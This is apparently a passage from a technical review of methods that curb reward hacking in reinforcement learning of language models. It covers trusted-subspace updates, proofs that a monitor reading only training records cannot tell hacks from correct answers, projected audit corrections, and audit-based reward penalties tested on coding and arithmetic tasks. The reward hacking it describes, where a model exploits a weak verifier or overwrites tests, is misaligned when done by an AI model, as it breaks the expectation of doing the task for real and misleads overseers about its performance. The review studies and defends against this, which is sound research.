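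The evidence on whether principal directions are bad for reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built their updates entirely from the leading directions of the pretrained matrices and got most of the usual improvement in mathematics. Whether an update stays in principal directions therefore seems too crude a test of whether it will work. The test also concerns general ability, and none of these three studies measured whether hacks and honest solutions use different directions.

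### Would any small subspace do?

Morris and colleagues' main result, that a model can improve at mathematics with very few trainable numbers, makes TDGA's success harder to interpret. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model in Deng and colleagues' experiment, by adjusting only 252 numbers that control fixed random combinations of directions. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.7% to 45.0%, compared with 48.0% when all 3 billion parameters were trained.

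Even rank-1 TDGA allows far more freedom than that. An update to a matrix with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has 4 million dimensions, and a rank-1 trusted subspace leaves 2,000 of them open. A language model has hundreds of such matrices. That should be more than enough freedom for honest learning, and it could easily be enough for a simple hack. If TDGA blocks the hack, the choice of directions probably matters more than the number of dimensions.

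Restricting updates to randomly chosen parameters can also work well for honest learning. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained only a random 1% of the parameters in small Qwen models. Nearly all of the 20 random selections they tried matched or beat full training in mathematics and a sorting task. However, the restricted runs needed much higher learning rates than full training and collapsed more often.

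TDGA therefore needs a comparison with a random subspace of the same rank, which Deng and colleagues don't report. If a random subspace delayed hacking just as long, the benefit would come from restricting the update in any way, and the clean warm-up would be unnecessary. If the model hacked quickly in a random subspace but not in the trusted one, the clean directions would explain the delay. A subspace derived from supervised training on unrelated text would be an even stricter control.

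Yang and colleagues show how to make such a comparison fair. They strengthened the part of a single GRPO update that overlapped with the pretrained principal directions, while keeping the total size of each layer's update the same. Accuracy fell as the overlap increased, but adding a random component of matched size did much less harm. Because the updates were the same size, the difference must have come from their direction. The same design could test whether TDGA's trusted directions matter.

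Without this matching, TDGA may delay hacking partly by taking smaller steps. If a matrix has 2,000 outputs and the gradient is equally large along all of them, rank-1 projection keeps about 2% of the gradient's length. Rank-10 projection with equal weights keeps 0.7%, because it includes ten directions but multiplies each by 0.1. Real gradients are more concentrated, and clean directions should capture more of them than this example assumes, so the actual reduction is probably smaller.

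How much the reduction matters depends on the optimiser, which Deng and colleagues don't name. Adam would cancel most of a steady reduction, but it could also move the step outside the trusted subspace. Smaller steps are unlikely to explain the whole delay in hacking, since hacking started latest with the rank-1 version, whose weight doesn't shrink the gradient along its direction. A run of plain reinforcement learning with a lower learning rate would show how much of the delay comes from slower training alone.

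The warm-up may also give TDGA an advantage over the other methods in the table, which don't get the clean examples. Those examples contain information about correct answers that the verifier's rewards don't. Deng and colleagues don't make clear whether reinforcement learning continues from the warmed-up model or the original one. If it continues from the warmed-up model, some of the benefit could come from better starting weights rather than the projection. A fair comparison would give every method the same warm-up and include a model trained only on the clean data.

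Deng and colleagues call their work a preliminary study, shared to encourage feedback. They plan to update the trusted directions during training and say they have already seen positive results, but they give no figures. Updated directions could let honest learning continue after the warm-up directions stop being useful. However, they would have to come from fresh clean training, because directions taken from the reinforcement learning run itself might already include the hack.

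## Correcting the update with audited answers

Clean data contain no hacks, so they can't show whether a trusted direction also makes hacks more likely. Audits can show this because they check whether an accepted response is correct, for example with a larger test suite that takes too much compute to run on every response. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that no method can be guaranteed to reduce hacking without also making correct answers less likely, unless it uses some outside information. They then use audits to correct the update.

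### What the training record can't reveal

In the proofs, a method can use every prompt, response, reward, parameter and gradient from training, and anything it can compute from them. The only information it lacks is which accepted responses are correct.

Suppose the verifier accepts two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. In one possible world, A is correct and B is a hack, and in another, the reverse is true. If we train the same model in both worlds with the same random seed, the first batch of responses is the same. The rewards are also the same, because the verifier accepts A and B in both worlds. The first update is therefore the same, and so is every later batch and update, so the two training records stay identical however long training continues.

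A monitor that reads only the record must reach the same verdict in both worlds. If it labels A correct, it is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds add to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help, since both worlds contain them. The monitor also can't reliably tell whether there are any hacks, because a third world, in which A and B are both correct, produces the same record. Its detection rate therefore equals its false alarm rate.

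The earlier argument about penalties also limits corrections to the update. Moya and colleagues say that training achieves selective control if it makes hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely. Any correction computed from the record is the same in both worlds, so it can't achieve selective control in both. Random choices by the method don't change this, because they carry no information about which world is real.

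Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved an earlier result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, showing that without some assumption about how the observed reward can differ from the true one, every agent does badly in the worst case. In their example, a robot observes a high reward for standing in the shower. If it suspects that reward is false and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the false one.

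### What the limits leave open

These results rule out guarantees that cover every possible definition of correctness, including absurd ones. In the arithmetic game, one absurd definition would count a trivial test as correct and an honest solution as a hack. Anyone who has read the task can reject that definition, and so can a language model monitor, because it has information about the task's purpose that doesn't come from the verifier's rewards.

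The success of other methods also depends on extra data or assumptions. Wong and colleagues' probe learned from labelled hacks, Deng and colleagues' trusted subspace comes from clean data, and the argument for gradient regularisation assumes that the true reward is smooth. These limits don't show that any of the methods fails.

Some assumptions lead to a guarantee too weak to use. A KL penalty, for example, limits how far the probability of a hack can move from its value in the reference model. Two inequalities in the paper together imply that, if training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, this probability changes by at most

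$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p(0)}{2\beta}},$$

where $p(0)$ is the initial acceptance. With $p(0) = 0.5$, keeping the change below 0.1 would take a penalty strength of 25. At $\beta = 0.05$, the strength in Zhao and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, the bound is 2.2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1.

Knowing how often the verifier makes mistakes isn't enough either. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) adjusts training for assumed error rates. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Replacing each reward $r$ with $(r - 0.2)/0.7$ makes the expected reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every accepted response then gets a reward of 1.14. The adjustment is right on average if errors are random, but a hack is accepted every time, so its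 average reward is 1.14 instead of 0.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found no tests of such adjustments on errors that a model can learn to exploit. It also reports that one adjustment failed on wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

### Building the correction

The correction starts from two gradients. Let $g_R$ be the gradient of acceptance, which ordinary training follows, and let $h$ be the gradient of the probability of a hack, which audits make it possible to estimate. Subtracting a multiple of $h$ from the update pushes hacks down, but it can push correct answers down too, because the two share parameters. Projected audit correction therefore removes the component of $h$ along $g_R$ and subtracts only the rest:

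$$h_\perp = h - k\,g_R, \quad k = \frac{g_R\cdot h}{\|g_R\|^2}, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = g_R - \lambda h_\perp .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. Since $h_\perp$ is perpendicular to $g_R$, subtracting it doesn't change how fast acceptance rises at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so when the correction slows the growth of hacks, correct answers grow faster by the same amount.

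In the two-dimensional example with $s_G = (1, 0)$, $s_H = (0.5, 1)$ and a hacked share of 0.5, correct answers and hacks each have probability 0.25. The hack gradient is $h = 0.25 \times (0.5, 1) = (0.125, 0.25)$, and the reward gradient is $g_R = (0.375, 0.25)$. Their dot product is 0.109 and $\|g_R\|^2$ is 0.203, so $k = 0.54$ and

$$h_\perp = (0.125,\ 0.25) - 0.54\,(0.375,\ 0.25) = (-0.077,\ 0.115).$$

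The table shows how fast each probability changes. The raw correction subtracts $\lambda h$ without the projection.

| Correction | Correct answers | Hacks | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| Raw, strength 2 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Raw, strength 10 | −0.22 | −0.67 | −0.89 |
| Projected, strength 2 | +0.13 | +0.07 | +0.20 |
| Projected, strength 10 | +0.29 | −0.08 | +0.20 |

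At strength 10, the raw correction makes correct answers less likely, while the projected correction makes them more likely and hacks less likely. The projected correction makes hacks less likely only above a strength of about 5.7. But hacks start to fall as a share of accepted responses at only about 0.4, because the probability of correct answers then grows faster than that of hacks.

The raw correction also reduces hacks and raises correct answers in this example at any strength between 1.4 and 3. But that range depends on gradients that change during training, so a strength that works at one step may be too high or too low at another.

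### The same correction as a reward penalty

Under plain gradient steps, both corrections are equivalent to changing the reward. The vector $h$ is the average score vector with hacks weighted 1 and all other responses weighted 0, so subtracting $\lambda h$ has the same effect as lowering every hack's reward by $\lambda$. Hacks earn 0 at strength 1, where the model trains directly on correctness, and −1 at strength 2.

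The projected update can be rearranged in the same way:

$$g_R - \lambda h_\perp = (1 + \lambda k)\,g_R - \lambda h .$$

With $\lambda = 10$ and $k = 0.54$, each correct answer gets a reward of 6.4 and each hack gets −3.6. Dividing both by 6.4 gives 1 and −0.57. The projected correction at strength 10 therefore points in the same direction as the raw correction at strength 1.57, but with a step 6.4 times as long.

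As the projected correction gets stronger, the equivalent penalty approaches but never exceeds $1/k$, here 1.86, the penalty at which acceptance would stop rising. So projection limits the relative size of the penalty and recalculates it as the gradients change. Changing the reward could produce any update direction that projection can.

### The theorem

Moya and colleagues prove their guarantee for gradient flow under three assumptions:

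1. The probabilities of correct answers and hacks vary smoothly with the parameters, and neither reaches zero.
2. The audits cover every hack that the model has any chance of producing during the run.
3. The correction stays strong enough, meaning that $\|h_\perp\|^2/p \ge \kappa q$ throughout for some positive constant $\kappa$, where $p$ is the acceptance and $q$ is the hacked share.

Under the first two assumptions, acceptance keeps its ordinary rate of growth at each moment, and hacks become less likely whenever $\lambda\|h_\perp\|^2$ exceeds $g_R \cdot h$, the rate at which ordinary training would raise them. Correct answers then become more likely. The third assumption adds a bound on the hacked share over time:

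$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big).$$

$D$ is an upper limit on how fast ordinary training raises the log-ratio of hacks to correct answers, a rate that combines hack bias and leakage. In the example, this rate is 0.0625 and $\kappa$ can be at most 0.077. If those values held throughout the run, the bound at strength 10 would fall from 0.5 towards 0.02.

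They might not hold. The gradients of the two probabilities add up to $g_R$, so their components perpendicular to $g_R$ are equal and opposite. $h_\perp$ therefore can't be longer than the gradient for correct answers, which normally shrinks as those answers disappear. When a model almost always hacks, the correction has little signal to use, just as GRAFT can't learn honest skills without honest solutions. Audits should therefore be more useful before hacking becomes dominant.

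### Missing audits and wrong labels

Not every response has to be audited. If each accepted response is audited with probability $\rho$ and each hack found gets a weight of $1/\rho$, the estimate of $h$ is right on average. With $\rho = 0.25$, for example, each hack found counts four times. The estimate gets noisier as $\rho$ falls, so an individual training step may fail to oppose hacking.

A permanent gap in coverage is more serious. If the audits never check one kind of hack, the correction opposes it only to the extent that its gradient resembles those of the audited hacks. This can still be enough. The correction reduces hacking overall if it is strong enough and the projected gradients of audited hacks and of all hacks have a positive dot product.

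The theorem assumes that audits are always right, but random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose an auditor labels a fraction $a$ of correct answers as hacks and a fraction $b$ of hacks as correct, regardless of what the responses contain. The estimate of $h$ then includes part of the gradient for correct answers. After projection, that gradient is exactly opposite to $h_\perp$, so the expected correction is $(1 - a - b)\,h_\perp$. With $a = b = 0.1$, the correction keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. In the raw correction, by contrast, the mislabelled correct answers add a push against all correct answers.

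Systematic mistakes by an auditor can shift training towards one kind of hack. An auditor that always approves that kind gives the same labels as one that has never seen it, so the effect on training is similar to that of a monitor with a blind spot.

The guarantee also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If it rejects some, training may make those rarer, which can lower total correctness even when accepted correct answers become more common. For example, if accepted correct answers rose from 40% to 45% of responses while rejected correct answers fell from 10% to 2%, total correctness would drop from 50% to 47%. Audits of accepted responses wouldn't reveal the drop. Correct answers that the verifier rejects are common in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a check of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because of language, formatting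 or notation.

### Tests in bandits and on the digit task

Moya and colleagues first tested the correction in a bandit like the one described earlier, with exact gradients and full audits. Correct answers, hacks and rejected responses each started with a probability of one third. Under the projected correction at strength 6, correct answers became more likely and hacks less likely throughout. The raw correction at the same strength initially made both less likely. Hacks became more likely when training used gradient regularisation and when it used no correction. A neural policy gave the same pattern.

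Using the same strength for both corrections favours the projected one. At the start of this bandit, the projected correction at strength 6 is equivalent to a reward penalty of only 1.4. By the same calculation, a raw correction of any strength between about 1.3 and 4.1 would have lowered hacks and raised correct answers at first. The comparison shows that projection keeps the penalty from being too large, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen penalty would have failed.

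In a separate test, the researchers varied the fraction of possible hacks that a fixed set of audits covered, from none to all. More coverage led to fewer hacks at the end of training, including hacks the audits didn't cover. In the neural bandit, wide coverage brought hacks close to zero.

The language model test used Qwen2-0.5B on the digit-replacement task, in which the verifier checks only the last pair of digits. Each of the 20 rounds worked as follows:

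1. Sample eight responses to each of two prompts.
2. Audit each accepted response with probability $\rho$.
3. Estimate $g_R$ and $h$ from these 16 responses, and compute $h_\perp$.
4. Take the ordinary GRPO step with AdamW.
5. Subtract a step along $h_\perp$, at least as long as the AdamW step.

Applying the correction after AdamW prevents the optimiser from rescaling it. The table gives results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

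| Training | Audited | Acceptance | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Raw correction | Half | 99.1% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
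| Raw correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Both corrections reversed the collapse in every run. With a quarter of accepted responses audited, the projected correction used an average of 72 audits per run instead of 292.6 and still reached 95.2% correctness. A second starting model, trained on a different mixture of demonstrations, gave similar results with full audits.

Projection didn't improve the final result, but it helped early on. With full audits, correctness on a small set of prompts kept for tracking progress was 85.0% after five rounds with projection and 65.6% without it. The raw correction also pushed acceptance below its starting value in four of five runs, though acceptance later recovered.

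The two methods probably converge because they become almost identical late in training. When the verifier accepts every response in a batch, the estimate of $g_R$ is zero, so there is nothing to project away. If the verifier accepted 99% of responses and responses were independent, this would happen in about 85% of batches of 16.

The results leave the value of a special correction uncertain. When every accepted response is audited, the correctness labels could serve directly as the reward. The experiment doesn't compare the correction with this alternative.

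### Correcting the reward instead

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how best to correct rewards with a limited number of audits. They trained Qwen3-4B on Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment and Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown-Code. In both cases, they started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its responses and trained it for another 40 steps. The audits used a reliable check, such as the real LeetCode tests.

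The obvious correction gives a caught hack the reward of an ordinary wrong answer, but that does nothing in a group that contains only hacks and wrong answers. Li, Wang and colleagues instead give the hack −2.5 on LeetCode, as far below a wrong answer's 0.5 as the original 3.5 is above it. This reverses the group's advantages. With one hack and three wrong answers, the hack's weight changes from +1.5 to −1.5, and the update pushes it down as hard as it would have pushed it up. (Their standard deviation divides by one less than the group's size, which is why the weight isn't 1.73 as in earlier examples.)

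The choice of penalty mattered even when they audited every accepted response. Giving hacks the reward of a wrong answer left hacking at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in the last ten steps of three LeetCode runs. The harsher penalty eliminated it in all three. As under perfect screening, correct solutions that replace the tests still earn full reward, which can sustain the habit of replacing them. In the two-dimensional example, too, hacks still grow at a rate of 0.03 when their reward is set to 0, but shrink when it is set to −1.

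The choice of responses to audit mattered as much. GRPO gives an accepted response more weight when few others in its group pass. In a group of 16, a hack has a weight of 3.75 if it is the only accepted response, 0.97 if it is one of eight, and 0.25 if it is one of 15. The researchers therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest accepted responses, until they had checked a third of all accepted responses. With the harsher penalty, this nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three LeetCode runs. Auditing groups in random order left the hacking rate between 36% and 52%, even with almost twice as many audits.

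They also tested projected audit correction on Countdown-Code, where it performed much worse than on the digit task. The table gives results for the last ten training steps. The target audit rate was 28% of accepted responses for every method except the full audit.

| Method | Hacks | Correct | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected audit correction | 64.8% | 18.1% | 2,006 |
| The same correction without projection | 15.2% | 26.5% | 1,639 |
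| Harsher penalty, random groups | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
| Harsher penalty, single responses, weighted by 1/ρ | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Harsher penalty, groups with fewest passes first | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Harsher penalty, every accepted response | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

Each row is a single run. The researchers tested a modified projection because the original made the policy collapse within one step when they trained all the model's parameters. In the digit experiment, they had trained only an adapter. The modified projection takes AdamW's rescaling into account, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Still, projection made hacking worse here. A likely reason is that it protects the growth of acceptance, and much of that growth came from hacks.

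The weighted penalty on single responses has the same expected gradient as a raw audit correction of the right strength, but it did far better than the unprojected correction. So the size of the correction, or how it entered the optimiser's step, probably matters a lot.

In three runs, a penalty that weighted audited hacks by $1/\rho$ suppressed hacking, but its accuracy on new problems ended 6.1 to 11.8 points below that of the penalty that started with the groups that had the fewest passes. A full audit stayed within about two points of the latter. The weighted penalty is designed to give the same average update as a full audit without division by the standard deviation, so the loss seems to come largely from noise. With $\rho = 0.28$, a single caught hack receives a reward of −5.94, while uncaught hacks in the same group keep their full 1.2. Projected audit correction uses the same kind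 of weighting, so it may lose accuracy in the same way.

The correction can also fail if too few responses are audited. On LeetCode, Li, Wang and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passes first. This prevented hacking when they audited 20% of accepted responses, but left the hacking rate above 40% when they audited 10%. Training needed even more correction in Egashira and colleagues' setup, where the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, preventing a collapse there took an accurate verifier on every second training step, and the model still kept writing the word.
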